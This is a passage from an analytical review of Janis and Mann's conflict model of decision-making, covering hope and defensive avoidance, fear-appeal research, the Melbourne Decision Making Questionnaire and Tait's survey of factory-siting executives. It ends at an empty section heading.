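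They then had 58 students make the choice while electrodes on their palms detected the small changes in sweating that go with emotional arousal. The students rated the features, then heard that another company might buy one of the stores and withdraw its offer, which delayed their decision. They rated the features again, learned that both offers stood, chose, and rated the features a final time. The more a student's ratings had shifted, the less difficult the student said the decision had been (a correlation of −0.34). Students whose ratings shifted little stayed about equally aroused throughout, while the others calmed down.

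This fits the idea that reshaping one's values brings relief, though the timing weakens the support. Students who shifted their values more were more aroused just before the choice (0.26) and less aroused only after it (−0.27), so their relief may have come from finishing. The students also rated the difficulty of the choice afterwards, so those who had found it easy from the start might have shifted more simply because they had a clear favourite to shift towards.

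The link between shifting less and hypervigilance may have been due to chance. The students filled in four questionnaires with at least seven scales in total. If the scales were unrelated to shifting and to one another, there would still be roughly a 30% chance that at least one would show a significant link with shifting. The procrastination and buck-passing scales, which belong to the same questionnaire as the hypervigilance scale, showed no reliable link with shifting in either direction.

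In a final experiment, the researchers frustrated some participants before the choice by giving them hard anagrams and telling them that most people found them easy. Participants worn down by this shifted their valuations less. The researchers conclude that shifting takes the same mental effort as other ways of managing emotion. Another possible explanation is that frustrated participants took less care over their ratings.

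None of these participants had lost hope. They were choosing between two decent jobs, and many still shifted their values to favour one of them. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (2023), Simon and Read treat this as a normal part of thinking, which turns many conflicting cues into a conclusion and frees people from "the taxing state of conflict". They cite Janis and Mann on that point, but they also describe the process as overwhelmingly adaptive, which is hardly how Janis and Mann saw bolstering. If nearly everyone bends the evidence towards an early favourite, finding that someone did so isn't enough to show defensive avoidance. Janis and Mann's account needs evidence that people do it more, or more stubbornly, once they have given up on a better solution.

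### Telling defensive delay from the reasonable kind

Waiting or delegating doesn't by itself show that someone is avoiding a decision. Patients are right to wait for test results, and ministers are often right to give a technical question to engineers. Janis and Mann's criteria for vigilance suggest three signs to look for.

One difference between procrastination and useful delay is whether the search continues. A head teacher who receives a letter about her school's old concrete can improve her decision by postponing it, if she uses the six weeks of summer to get a second survey and ring every school with a spare hall. Leaving the letter in a drawer does not improve the decision. But the amount of searching can be misleading. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* argues that one option usually takes the lead during the decision, which gives people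 a reason to search selectively before they choose, contrary to what researchers used to assume. She might spend all summer collecting assurances that old concrete is strong. A better sign is whether she asks anyone whose answer could count against the option she favours.

Another sign is whether she has set a date, a trigger or a responsible person. "I'll decide when I know more" sets none of these, whereas "If the second surveyor hasn't reported by 20 August, the hall stays shut" meets the vigilance criterion of preparing for things to go wrong. If she has delegated the decision, the test is whether a named person has accepted it and has the authority and information to make it. The buildings officer who thinks he has received a copy for his files hasn't accepted it. A single extension proves little, since dates can slip for good reasons, but a date that moves repeatedly when nobody has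 learned anything new is probably there to comfort her.

The remaining sign is whether the person still takes in unwelcome evidence. According to Tait, Janis and Rausch found in 1970 that people's exposure to challenging information depends on their coping pattern, contrary to the older view that people simply prefer to hear what they already believe. Suppose that in July a similar roof collapses at a school in the next county. A head teacher who had sensibly postponed her decision would bring the date forward, or at least ring the other school. One who was avoiding the decision would say that the other building was older, or would not read past the headline.

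This sign is the hardest to fake. An official who wants to avoid a decision can appoint a committee and commission many reports, and still ignore their findings. The sign also distinguishes avoidance from complacency, as it did with the couple by the river.

Someone who dismisses a weak warning may have judged it correctly, but an observer who already thinks the danger is real will be tempted to call that avoidance. The fairest way to check is to ask the person beforehand what news would change their mind, and then see what they do when it comes.

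## Does losing hope of a good solution cause people to avoid a threat?

Janis thought that losing hope of a good solution causes people to avoid a threat, and he applied the idea to nuclear war. In *Problems of International Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age*, Janis (1986) wrote that anyone who discusses the danger has to begin with hope. He argued that people without hope won't want to think or talk about nuclear war, or listen to anyone else who does. He said that researchers like himself wouldn't spend their time studying how to resolve conflicts or teaching others about the threat if they had no hope. He called this "common knowledge" and added that his theory made lack of hope one of the major causes of defensive avoidance.

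Other explanations are plausible. People may avoid the subject of war because it is horrible, whether or not they think anyone can prevent one. Or they may have thought about it, seen nothing useful to do, and gone back to their own lives. To show that losing hope causes avoidance, a researcher would have to change people's hope without changing their view of the danger. This is difficult because several other beliefs tend to change along with hope.

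### What hope means in the model

Suppose a laboratory finds arsenic in a farming family's well. The family can keep drinking the water, which may give them cancer, or pay for water deliveries, which would use up their savings for the children. They have hope, in the model's sense, if they think there might be a better option, such as a clean source deeper underground.

The grandfather thinks the laboratory mixed up the samples, so he sees little danger and doesn't need hope of a solution. The father believes the result but expects doctors to catch any cancer early. Like the couple who expected to survive on the roof, he is optimistic but may have no hope of a good solution. The mother is sure that the arsenic will make someone ill, but she has more hope of a solution than anyone else in the house because she has heard that a farm across the valley found clean water by drilling deeper.

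Health psychologists study a related belief called efficacy, the belief that a recommended action works and that one can carry it out. The family have high efficacy about the lorry, because they know the delivered water is clean and they have the firm's number. They may still have no hope, because paying for it is one of the two losses they dread. The mother has hope before anybody has recommended an action. Hope and efficacy usually rise together, since a remedy that works with a bearable loss is also a better solution.

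Breznitz (1986), in *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age*, distinguished illusory hope, which rests on denial and which new information keeps challenging, from "mature hope", which people hold while aware of the danger. Janis and Mann's hope is closer to the mature kind because it motivates people to search for a good solution. If the father says that somebody will come up with something and thinks no more about it, he is closer to passing the buck. A survey that measured only whether people felt hopeful would group him with the mother.

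### When giving up is reasonable

People can also lose hope because they have looked and found nothing, and then stopping is sensible. A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that having their own clean water would be worth £5,000 more to the family than the less bad of their two options, and that a test bore costs £500. Another bore is worth drilling if

p × G > c

where p is the chance that it finds clean water, G is the gain if it does, and c is its cost. With these numbers, p has to be above 10%.

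A geologist tells the family that there is a 40% chance of clean water under the farm, and that a single bore would hit it half the time if it is there. The first bore therefore has a 20% chance of success. Its expected gain is £1,000, so they drill. If they miss, the chance that the water exists falls to

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25

The second bore has a 12.5% chance of success and an expected gain of £625, so they drill again. If that misses too, the chance that there is clean water to find falls to about 14%. A third bore would have a 7% chance of success and an expected gain of £357, which is less than it costs, so they stop drilling and ring the lorry firm. They have become pessimistic, but they haven't avoided the threat.

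Their neighbour has the same arsenic in his well and the same two options. He says there is no clean water in the valley and doesn't drill. He might be right, but he has no evidence. We could find out what is stopping him by offering him a free bore. The family would accept one even after two misses, because a free 7% chance of clean water is worth taking. If the neighbour refuses, money can't be the reason, and perhaps he doesn't want to spend another month thinking about arsenic.

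An economist could add his distress to the formula as another cost, e, so that he drills only if

p × G > c + e

If a month of worry is as bad for him as losing £1,200, he will turn down even a free first bore, because its expected gain is only £1,000. On this view, his refusal is reasonable for a man who hates worrying. Janis and Mann would still call it defensive, because he is deciding by how the search feels and not by its chance of success. They would also expect his distress to make him underestimate p, the chance of finding water, so that he can stop thinking about it.

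The more people stand to gain from a solution, the less a poor chance of success justifies giving up. If clean water were worth £50,000 to the family, a bore with any chance above 1% of finding it would be worth drilling. But higher stakes also make the subject more distressing, so people may be most tempted to stop searching when the search is most worthwhile.

### A warning with no way out

Janis and Mann's four questions imply that, if changing course also looks dangerous, a stronger warning that offers no better solution should move complacent people to avoidance, unless they can think of a solution themselves. The warning should lead to vigilance only when people also see a credible solution and have time to use it.

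| | Nothing better in sight | A credible better option in sight |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak warning** | Carries on without worrying | Carries on without worrying |
| **Strong warning** | Avoids the subject | Searches and weighs the options, if there is time |

A researcher could easily miss the change from complacency to avoidance, because a farmer who thinks his water is safe and a farmer who can't bear to think about it both keep drinking it. If an experiment recorded only who switched to delivered water, a strong warning with no remedy would seem to have no effect, even though it had made the frightened farmer harder to reach. As with the couple by the river, only the farmers' reactions to further news would tell them apart.

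The prediction depends on people having no hope apart from what the leaflet gives them. Some may assume that the council wouldn't test wells without a plan for bad results, so they might search harder after a strong warning even if the leaflet offers no remedy. A proper test would therefore measure people's hope as well as vary the message.

Peace campaigners in the 1980s also worried that hopelessness would make people avoid the threat of nuclear war. The paediatrician Helen Caldicott had drawn thousands of people into the movement with speeches describing what a small warhead would do to the town where she was speaking. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) advised activists on how to talk about nuclear weapons without deepening the public's "psychic numbing". It recommended anger, love, hope and action. That advice is sensible if hopelessness makes people numb, but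 researchers had hardly tested whether it does.

### Experiments on hope and control

The Yale experiment reported in *Coping with serious threat* tried to test the claim directly. In the first session, participants answered a survey about how threatening they found nuclear war and how involved they were in doing something about it. In the second, they watched a film that made the threat vivid. Half then received a message meant to give them hope that people could avert a nuclear war, and the rest received a control message. Another survey measured which arms policies they supported, how much they tended to avoid the threat, and how ready they were to act against it.

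If Janis and Mann were right, the group with more hope should have avoided the threat less and confronted it more. But the researchers found no evidence that the message had raised anyone's hope, and they concluded that the experiment was an inadequate test. Comparing two equally hopeful groups couldn't test the theory. It isn't very surprising that a single message failed to raise hope in people who already had beliefs about the arms race and had just been frightened by a film.

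Keinan (1987) asked a related question with 101 undergraduates, who solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit. They were under stress they could control, stress they couldn't control, or no stress. The students under stress were more likely to answer before they had considered all the alternatives, and they went through them less systematically. The way students went through the alternatives was related to whether their answers were correct. Whether they could control the stress made no difference.

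This result is weak evidence against Janis and Mann's expectation that people with more hope search better, because control over a source of stress is different from hope of solving a problem. The students' problems had correct answers, which they could reasonably expect to find regardless of what was happening around them. The result is a bigger problem for the model's explanation of hasty, disorderly searching. Janis and Mann attributed such searching to the belief that time is running out, but these students searched that way with no deadline. Stress may damage people's thinking directly, whatever they believe about their chances of success or the time left.

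*Decisions Under Distress* describes an experiment that came closer to changing what people believed about their ability to cope. The researchers used positive or negative feedback to put participants into a "challenge" state, in which people find a situation demanding but think they have the resources to deal with it, or a "threat" state, in which they think the demands exceed their resources. A third group had no stress. All three groups then estimated quantities that people usually work out by adjusting a number they know. For example, someone who doesn't know how long Mars takes to go round the Sun may start from the Earth's 365 days and adjust upwards. The challenge group adjusted further from their starting points than the threat group, and differences in how their hearts and blood vessels responded accounted for part of this.

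Random assignment makes this better evidence about causes than a survey would be. It suggests that people who feel able to cope put more thought into a problem, which is roughly what Janis and Mann would expect. However, estimating the length of a planet's year doesn't threaten anyone, and adjusting an estimate too little is different from refusing to think about a problem. The feedback may also have changed people's mood or confidence, as well as their sense of being able to cope.

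A rival explanation of avoidance doesn't involve hope. *Choosing to avoid* examines consumer decisions that set one important goal against another, such as how much safety to give up in a car in return for other benefits. It argues that people keep what they have because this spares them from facing the trade-off and the bad consequences of each option. If so, a farmer might ignore the arsenic because comparing the risk of cancer with his children's savings is painful, even if he thinks there may be clean water deeper down. Janis and Mann would expect that farmer to keep searching. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the pain of the trade-off and the hope of escaping it independently.

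### Living with the bomb

Surveys about nuclear war are the largest body of evidence on how people react to a threat they feel they can't escape. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. Most expected such a war to destroy everything and kill them. Yet they seldom worried about it, and they did nothing beyond telling interviewers that they supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

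Fiske gives a simpler explanation than avoidance for at least the inaction. Most people pay little attention to politics and do little beyond voting, whatever the issue, so a citizen who hasn't written to Congress about missiles probably hasn't written about other issues either. Low worry isn't clear evidence of avoidance, because complacent people can look just as calm as people who are avoiding a threat.

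Surveys from the 1950s and the 1980s allow a rough comparison. In the 1950s about 40% of people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and by the 1980s about 70% did. Yet Fiske found that the public's overall response had stayed remarkably steady for four decades. If despair about survival were enough to cause avoidance, one might expect people to have avoided the subject more as despair spread. But a person who doesn't expect to survive a war may still think that governments can prevent one. In Janis and Mann's terms that person has hope, and these surveys give little evidence of whether that kind of hope rose or fell.

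People who acted tended to believe that action was worthwhile. Antinuclear activists thought that nuclear war was preventable, though not survivable, and that citizens could influence their government. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that war was survivable but not preventable. Each group had found a course it considered better than waiting, as the model would suggest. Activists also reported less hopelessness in some studies, but they had more support from friends and family, and campaigning may itself make people feel that they can influence events. Fiske's evidence is mostly correlational and can't show whether the beliefs or the action came first.

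An American network's broadcast of the television drama *The Day After* in November 1983 was closer to an experiment. The film depicted the aftermath of a nuclear war in detail but didn't discuss policy or what citizens might do, so it was close to a strong warning with no way out. Afterwards, people reported feeling more hopeless and less eager to survive such a war, whether or not they had watched it. Janis and Mann would expect avoidance at this point.

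People paid more attention to the threat instead of avoiding it, though this faded within weeks. They thought about nuclear war more often and were much less likely to say that they put it out of their minds. Some rang an antinuclear information line or contacted campaign groups, mainly to learn more. People's views on arms control and their sense of political influence didn't change.

This evidence counts against the idea that a frightening message without a remedy quickly makes people look away, but it doesn't refute it. The people who rang may already have had some hope, while those who felt hopeless may have changed the channel. Interest may have faded because people were avoiding the threat or just because the news moved on. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have had to follow the same individuals, measuring their hope before the broadcast and their interest in new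 information after it.

A dissertation from the University of California, *The possibility of nuclear war*, found that people who were more distressed by the threat also tried harder to avoid thinking about it and to see it more positively. Successful avoidance would lower distress, so perhaps these people tried to avoid the subject and failed, or perhaps distress makes people try every way of coping. Appraisals of the threat, ways of coping and emotions together predicted how politically active people were, but this doesn't show how much hope contributed.

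Researchers still use Janis's pairing of fear with hope. Knopf (2024), in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, suggests that leaders have shown restraint partly because they combine a healthy fear of nuclear war with the hope of avoiding it. In Janis's view, leaders would need both, fear as a reason to hold back and hope as a reason to look for a way out. But researchers can't test this with a randomized experiment on leaders, and the absence of nuclear war has many other possible explanations, including deterrence.

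### Frightening messages

Researchers have run far more experiments on health warnings than on nuclear war. In 1953 Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students talks on dental hygiene, some more frightening than others. The more frightening the talk, the less the students changed their habits. The usual interpretation is that too much fear made students reject the message.

This experiment helped inspire the claim that moderate fear persuades best, although in its own results persuasion fell steadily as fear increased. It is also poor evidence about hope, because the students had an easy and effective remedy in looking after their teeth. If they were avoiding the message, they did so because it was unpleasant, not because they had lost hope of a solution.

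Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992 and based partly on earlier work by Hovland, Janis and Kelley, gives remedies a larger role. It explains a person's reaction to a frightening message in two steps. People first judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm is and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they judge their efficacy.

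When a threat is high, people with high efficacy turn to danger control and deal with the threat itself, for example by booking a vaccination, while people with low efficacy turn to fear control and deal with their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a recent study of American students, lists the signs of fear control as avoidance, rejecting the message, minimising the danger and processing information defensively. Most of these would also count as defensive avoidance in Janis and Mann's model.

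Witte and Janis and Mann make similar predictions about frightened people who see no remedy. But Witte asks whether people trust a recommended action, while Janis and Mann ask whether they expect to find any good solution. A smoker who doubts that nicotine patches will help him may still hope that something else will.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening messages do harm when they lack a statement of efficacy. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler, et al., 2015), a meta-analysis of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, distinguishes two versions of the claim. In the strong version, such a message backfires, leaving people less inclined to protect themselves than if they had never received it. In the weak version, the message just works less well than one that included a statement of efficacy.

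The evidence supported the weak version and not the strong one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29) relative to a comparison group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received such a message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was effective or that they could carry it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

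Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the claim that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones. Earlier reviews had often combined experiments with only two levels of fear, but what one researcher considers moderate another may consider mild. To avoid this problem, they used only experiments that compared several levels. Very frightening messages didn't do worse than moderate ones, which is evidence against the idea that intense fear by itself drives people into avoidance.

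Researchers still disagree about whether frightening messages work. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that an earlier review by Witte and Allen found benefits on some outcomes, one by de Hoog and colleagues found no effect, and one by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found harmful effects. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* calls the effectiveness of these messages controversial but reports a general consensus, supported by three meta-analyses, that it helps to tell people how they can deal with a threat.

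These experiments have three limitations as tests of Janis and Mann's claim. First, omitting a statement about efficacy from a leaflet doesn't make readers forget what they already know, and most smokers know that giving up would help them. Second, only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear directly, so we don't know how frightened the participants were in most of them. Third, the outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour about a particular risk or remedy. Someone could agree that smoking kills, and even intend to stop, but still throw away every later leaflet unread.

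According to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), the experiments in the analysis took place between 1962 and 2014, so the analysis did not include the 1953 dental study. One study would have contributed little to the pooled estimate, but later experiments have supported Janis's most famous result less than its reputation suggests.

Newer research generally supports the weak version. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* traced a path from seeing the virus as a threat, through fear, to following preventive measures. Among people with high efficacy, who thought they could protect themselves, the effect was 0.241 (95% confidence interval 0.117 to 0.384). Among people with low efficacy it was 0.030 (−0.093 to 0.150), so it could easily have been zero. If fear had strongly backfired in this group, the effect would have been clearly negative.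 These are relations between people's perceptions and behaviour, so they can't show that raising someone's efficacy would have changed what they did.

*The Impacts of Social Marketing Campaigns on Breast Cancer Awareness and Screening*, a recent review, describes an experiment in which researchers in China varied both threat and efficacy in messages to 488 women aged 25 to 50. Both affected the women's intention to examine their breasts, and the effect of one depended on the level of the other. Testing Janis and Mann's prediction requires this kind of design. But self-examination is simple and free, and the researchers measured whether women intended to do it, not whether they avoided hearing more about cancer.

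### Does the hopelessness come first?

Even if hopelessness and avoidance are reliably linked, avoidance could be causing the hopelessness. Breznitz describes denial as a series of defences, each of which people adopt when evidence defeats the one before. They first deny that a danger concerns them, then deny that it is urgent, and then tell themselves that they will be able to cope. When that fails, they deny responsibility: "It doesn't matter what I do, because it wouldn't change anything." He thought that most well-informed people had reached this stage with nuclear war, and that more frightening information would only push them further, until they refused to take in information at all.

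Janis would say that people stop thinking about a threat because they believe nothing will help. Breznitz treats that belief as one of the ways they stop. On his account, a neighbour who says there is no clean water in the valley does so because it excuses him from looking. Both accounts predict that hopeless people will avoid the subject, so surveys can't distinguish them, but an offer of real help might. If hopelessness caused the neighbour's avoidance, news that a nearby farm has found clean water should get him drilling. If it is an excuse, he will find a reason to dismiss the news, such as that the other farm sits on different rock.

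Breznitz's account suggests one reason the Yale message may not have raised anyone's hope, though a weak message would also have failed to raise it. His prediction about frightening information is also untested, and the people who looked for information after *The Day After* don't fit it well.

Some people may despair after a real search and then stop thinking about the danger, while others decide that a problem is hopeless so that they won't have to search. But not everyone who despairs avoids the subject. Breznitz thought the worst combination was to have neither denial nor hope, which he called resignation and depression. Janis and Mann's five patterns have no obvious place for someone in this state, who knows how bad things are and does nothing.

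The questionnaire that Mann and his colleagues built to measure the coping patterns doesn't settle the matter either. According to UBC Sauder's *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire* page, feeling "pessimistic about finding a good solution" counts towards a person's hypervigilance score, not towards procrastination or buck-passing, which is odd if lost hope distinguishes avoiders from people who panic.

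The claim that losing hope causes avoidance remains plausible but unproven. The Yale researchers designed a fair test of it but couldn't change how hopeful people were about finding a good solution. Experiments on health messages give much better support to a narrower claim, that people are more likely to act on a frightening message if they believe in a remedy. Either claim would justify including a workable remedy in a warning. But that doesn't mean officials should keep quiet about a danger until they have a remedy, because the best evidence so far gives little reason to think that the warning alone would do harm.

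## How well do the measurements and experiments support the model?

To test the model, researchers must identify which coping pattern a person is in, and they often use a questionnaire to do so. Leon Mann wrote one at Flinders University in 1982. In 1997 he and three colleagues published a shorter replacement, the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire. Other researchers have since translated it into more than a dozen languages and given it to groups ranging from high-school students to military aircrews.

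### The Melbourne questionnaire

People taking the questionnaire mark each of 22 statements about how they make decisions as true for them (2 points), sometimes true (1 point) or not true (0 points). The points add up to four separate scores.

| Scale | Number of statements | Highest score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | 6 | 12 | "I like to consider all the alternatives." |
| Buck-passing | 6 | 12 | "I prefer to leave decisions to others." |
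| Hypervigilance | 5 | 10 | "I cannot think straight if I have to make decisions in a hurry." |
| Procrastination | 5 | 10 | "I put off making decisions." |

The scales are reasonably consistent. Researchers rate consistency from 0 to 1, based on how similarly people answer the statements on one scale, and they usually want at least 0.70. Mann and his colleagues got figures from 0.74 to 0.87. *Validation and invariance across age and gender for the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire* (Filipe, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.75 to 0.86 for 523 Portuguese adults, and *Decision-Making and the Alternative Five Factor Personality Model* reports 0.70 to 0.79 for 1,562 Spaniards. Some translations of the questionnaire differ from the original, though. A Brazilian team dropped four statements, and the Swedish version has a different structure.

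The Portuguese and Spanish researchers both list the statement about pessimism as a sign of procrastination, but UBC Sauder assigns it to hypervigilance. The researchers' listing is a mistake, because the average scores that Filipe and colleagues report add up only if the statement belongs to hypervigilance.

Mann's earlier questionnaire covered bolstering. UBC Sauder's *Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire (DMQ)* describes it as having 31 statements and a single avoidance scale, which included putting decisions off, avoiding responsibility and "wishful bolstering of the least objectionable option". Filipe and colleagues describe six scales, one of them for rationalisation, so there may have been more than one version. The Melbourne questionnaire has no scale for bolstering or rationalisation.

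A head teacher who has talked herself into believing that her school's concrete roof is safe would therefore be hard to detect. She hasn't put off the decision or given it to anyone else, so she could score low on both avoidance scales. She might even score high on vigilance, because she remembers thinking about the roof a lot. The statement closest to bolstering is about spending a lot of time after a decision convincing oneself that it was right. It counts towards hypervigilance, and it doesn't cover the time before the decision, when bolstering can do the most harm.

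The two complacent patterns, unconflicted adherence and unconflicted change, have no scales of their own. According to Filipe and colleagues, Mann's team thought that the buck-passing and procrastination statements could also cover unconflicted adherence, and that rationalisation could cover unconflicted change. But the model is supposed to explain the difference between a couple who ignore a flood warning because they don't believe it and a couple who ignore it because they can't bear to think about it. If both couples score on the same scales, their scores can't show which couple would listen to a better forecast.

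### Four styles or one?

Mann and his colleagues also tested how many different things the statements measure. They first set vigilance against everything else, then separated hypervigilance from the forms of avoidance, and finally treated each way of coping as distinct. The last approach matched people's answers best.

Filipe and colleagues reached a similar result in Portugal. A single scale for all 22 statements fitted the answers badly, scoring 0.78 on an index where researchers want at least 0.90, while four related scales scored 0.94. A version with one general tendency behind all four scales also scored 0.94, so the researchers kept the original four related scales partly because they matched the theory. The Spanish researchers found the same four groups of statements among students and the general public, which is good evidence that the grouping is stable.

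The scales for poor coping overlap a great deal, however. In the Portuguese sample, the correlations between hypervigilance, buck-passing and procrastination ran from 0.69 to 0.72. Random error in people's answers makes correlations look weaker than they are, so researchers sometimes correct for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. For hypervigilance and procrastination this gives

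0.72 / √(0.79 × 0.78) ≈ 0.92

A value of 1 would mean that the two scales ranked people identically. The overlap was smaller in Spain, where the same two scales correlated at 0.47, or about 0.64 after the correction.

People who score high on the questionnaire's avoidance scale also tend to score high on its panic scale. This is compatible with the model, since someone who often finds decisions agonising might give up on some and panic over others. But Janis and Mann say that hope separates a person who avoids a decision from one who panics over it, and a questionnaire on which the same people tend to do both can't provide much evidence for that.

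Vigilance was almost uncorrelated with the other scales in both countries, with correlations from −0.12 to −0.09 in Portugal and from −0.17 to 0.07 in Spain. Many people apparently see themselves as careful deciders who also put things off. Someone can have both habits, but in the model a person can't be vigilant and avoidant about the same decision at the same moment.

### Comparing six countries

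*Cross-Cultural Differences in Self-Reported Decision-Making Style and Confidence* (Mann, 1998) reports the answers of 2,051 university students in the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Students from the three Western countries were more confident about their decisions. The East Asian students tended to score higher on buck-passing, procrastination and hypervigilance, and the Japanese students scored highest on procrastination and hypervigilance. Vigilance scores didn't differ between the cultures. Mann's team concluded that the model is useful for describing decisions in both Western and Asian cultures.

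The results show that the scales pick up differences the researchers expected, at least in confidence, but not that Japanese students decide worse. Some students may admit to faults out of politeness, or because denying them seems boastful. Passing a decision on can also be polite or sensible. One buck-passing statement is about preferring to let better-informed people decide, as many of us do with a surgeon. In Portugal, this statement averaged 0.98 out of 2, while the other buck-passing statements averaged between 0.49 and 0.67, and it was the most weakly related to the rest of the scale. People probably agreed with it for reasons that had little to do with dread.

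### A habit or a response to danger?

The statements in the Melbourne questionnaire are all about how someone makes decisions in general, but the model is about a particular decision. Janis and Mann would expect the same man to be complacent about his pension, vigilant about buying a house and avoidant about a lump in his neck, because he answers the model's four questions differently each time. His questionnaire scores might describe his usual habits quite well without helping his doctor predict what he will do about the lump.

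The Spanish results suggest that personality shapes these habits. People with high neuroticism, a lasting tendency to worry and feel distressed, scored higher on hypervigilance (a correlation of 0.57), procrastination (0.41) and buck-passing (0.38). In Portugal, people aged 18 to 25 scored higher than older adults on buck-passing (an average of 5.0 points against 3.1), hypervigilance and procrastination. Because the researchers surveyed everybody only once, they can't tell whether people learn to decide better with age or the generations differ.

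One of the Portuguese results does fit the theory. Janis and Mann expected avoidance to relieve stress and panic (hypervigilance) to increase it. When Filipe and colleagues analysed all the scales together with age and gender, hypervigilance had by far the strongest link with unpleasant feelings about making decisions (0.42, against 0.13 for buck-passing and no reliable link for procrastination). But some of the hypervigilance statements themselves describe unpleasant feelings, such as being under "tremendous time pressure", so some link was almost guaranteed.

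The Portuguese participants also rated their own decision-making skill. These ratings correlated with the scales for poor coping at −0.61 to −0.68, nearly as strongly as the scales correlated with each other. People who think they are bad at making decisions may agree with most unflattering statements about how they do it. Researchers would have to observe people making decisions to separate their behaviour from their opinion of themselves.

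### Does careful thinking peak at moderate stress?

Tait tested the model's prediction that people think most carefully under moderate stress on executives who had been deciding where to build or expand factories. She chose these decisions because they are among the most complex and important that a company makes. She reasoned that if even these decisions caused little stress, the finding would support Aldag's doubt about applying the model to organisations.

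In September 1984 she mailed questionnaires to about 950 manufacturing companies in the Michigan Chamber of Commerce. Executives at 438 companies replied, and 263 of these companies had made at least one such decision since 1978. About half of the respondents from those 263 companies were presidents or chief executives.

Tait wrote five questions to measure stress. They asked how stressful, risky and important the decision had been, how much time pressure there was, and how far the executive had initially lacked confidence that the company could find the best solution. The confidence question barely correlated with the other four (−0.10 to 0.01). Dropping it raised the reliability of the stress scale from 0.58 to 0.74.

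Dropping the question made sense for building a stress scale, but it was the closest Tait had to a measure of hope. The lack of correlation also fits Janis and Mann's model, which separates how threatening the options are from whether a better one exists. If Tait had kept the answers as a separate measure, she could have compared highly stressed executives who expected to find a good site with equally stressed ones who didn't. That comparison would have revealed more about defensive avoidance than the stress scores could.

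To measure vigilance, she asked how many sites the executives had considered, how many features of those sites they had researched, and to what extent they had estimated the risks and costs of a bad outcome and reexamined the alternatives. These questions cover the first six of the seven criteria for vigilance. She left out the seventh, planning for mishaps, because it concerns what happens after the choice.

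The four answers were only weakly correlated (0.08 to 0.24), so she analysed them separately. She concluded that vigilance isn't a single thing and considered this her main contribution to the theory. The finding is serious evidence against classifying people as simply vigilant or not. However, she measured each part of vigilance with only one question, and such rough measurements can look unrelated even when the things they measure are related.

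Tait then divided the executives into three groups of about equal size by stress score. The table gives each group's averages. The last two rows are ratings, in which higher numbers mean more care.

| What the executives reported | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites considered | 3.17 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| Number of features researched | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.76 |
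| Estimating risks and costs | 3.49 | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| Re-examining the alternatives | 2.60 | 2.69 | 3.34 |

Only the number of sites considered supported the predicted curve, and only weakly. On average, moderately stressed executives considered about half a site more than relaxed ones and three-quarters of a site more than highly stressed ones. If stress made no difference, chance would produce a pattern like this about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), above the usual 5% limit. The number of features researched also peaked in the middle, but answers varied so much within each group that the peak could easily have been due to chance.

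The more stressed the executives were, the more they estimated risks and re-examined alternatives. The model predicts instead that the most stressed executives would skimp on both.

Tait warned against trusting any single result because she ran 24 significance tests and counted any result below the 10% level as at least weakly significant. Chance alone should produce two or three such results, and she found five. If the tests were independent, chance would produce five or more about one time in twelve. The two steady rises are the most reliable of the five, since chance would produce each of them less than one time in a hundred.

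The other results were mostly negative. Executives who reported more vigilance weren't more satisfied with their decisions. Those who had felt less stress were more inclined to say they would choose the same kind of location again, perhaps because stressful decisions leave bad memories. Executives' ratings of the sites barely correlated with the published figures (0.05 on average), although the ratings of those who had researched more features matched slightly better. Her tests also found no evidence that vigilant or moderately stressed executives chose more consistently with their own ratings. But she calculated that some of these tests had at best a 10% chance of detecting a real difference, so we can conclude very little from them.

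### What the executives' answers might mean

Executives might really think more carefully the more worried they are. Aldag would expect this, since he thought office life seldom produces enough stress to impair anybody. Tait's scores are consistent with his view. Only seven of the 216 executives scored on her stress scale, which ran from 4 to 20, reached 18 or more. Her high-stress group was highly stressed compared with other executives choosing factory sites, but perhaps not compared with people fleeing a fire.

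If so, her executives may have covered only the middle of Janis and Mann's curve, near its top. The line is almost flat there, so ordinary error in people's answers could hide the bend. Tait mentions this possibility. It would reconcile her results with the model, but the model would then be nearly irrelevant to the everyday business decisions that Janis and Mann wanted it to cover.

Going over the options repeatedly may also not be a sign of good thinking. An executive who lies awake reconsidering a site he already rejected for good reasons, and imagining everything that could go wrong with the one he prefers, would score high on both measures that rose with stress. Tait pointed out that Janis and Mann don't say when more vigilance stops helping. They also don't explain how someone with a fixed amount of time should divide it between finding new options and studying the old ones. The highly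 stressed executives considered fewer sites and re-examined them more, which may have been a sensible use of a short time.

The executives may also have misremembered, since they were describing their feelings and thinking up to five years afterwards. Someone whose factory had failed might have remembered more stress than he felt. The executives also reported stress and care on the same form, so those who believed that worried managers are careful could have made their answers agree. And Tait heard from only one person per company, though others may have done most of the searching.

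### Other tests of the curve

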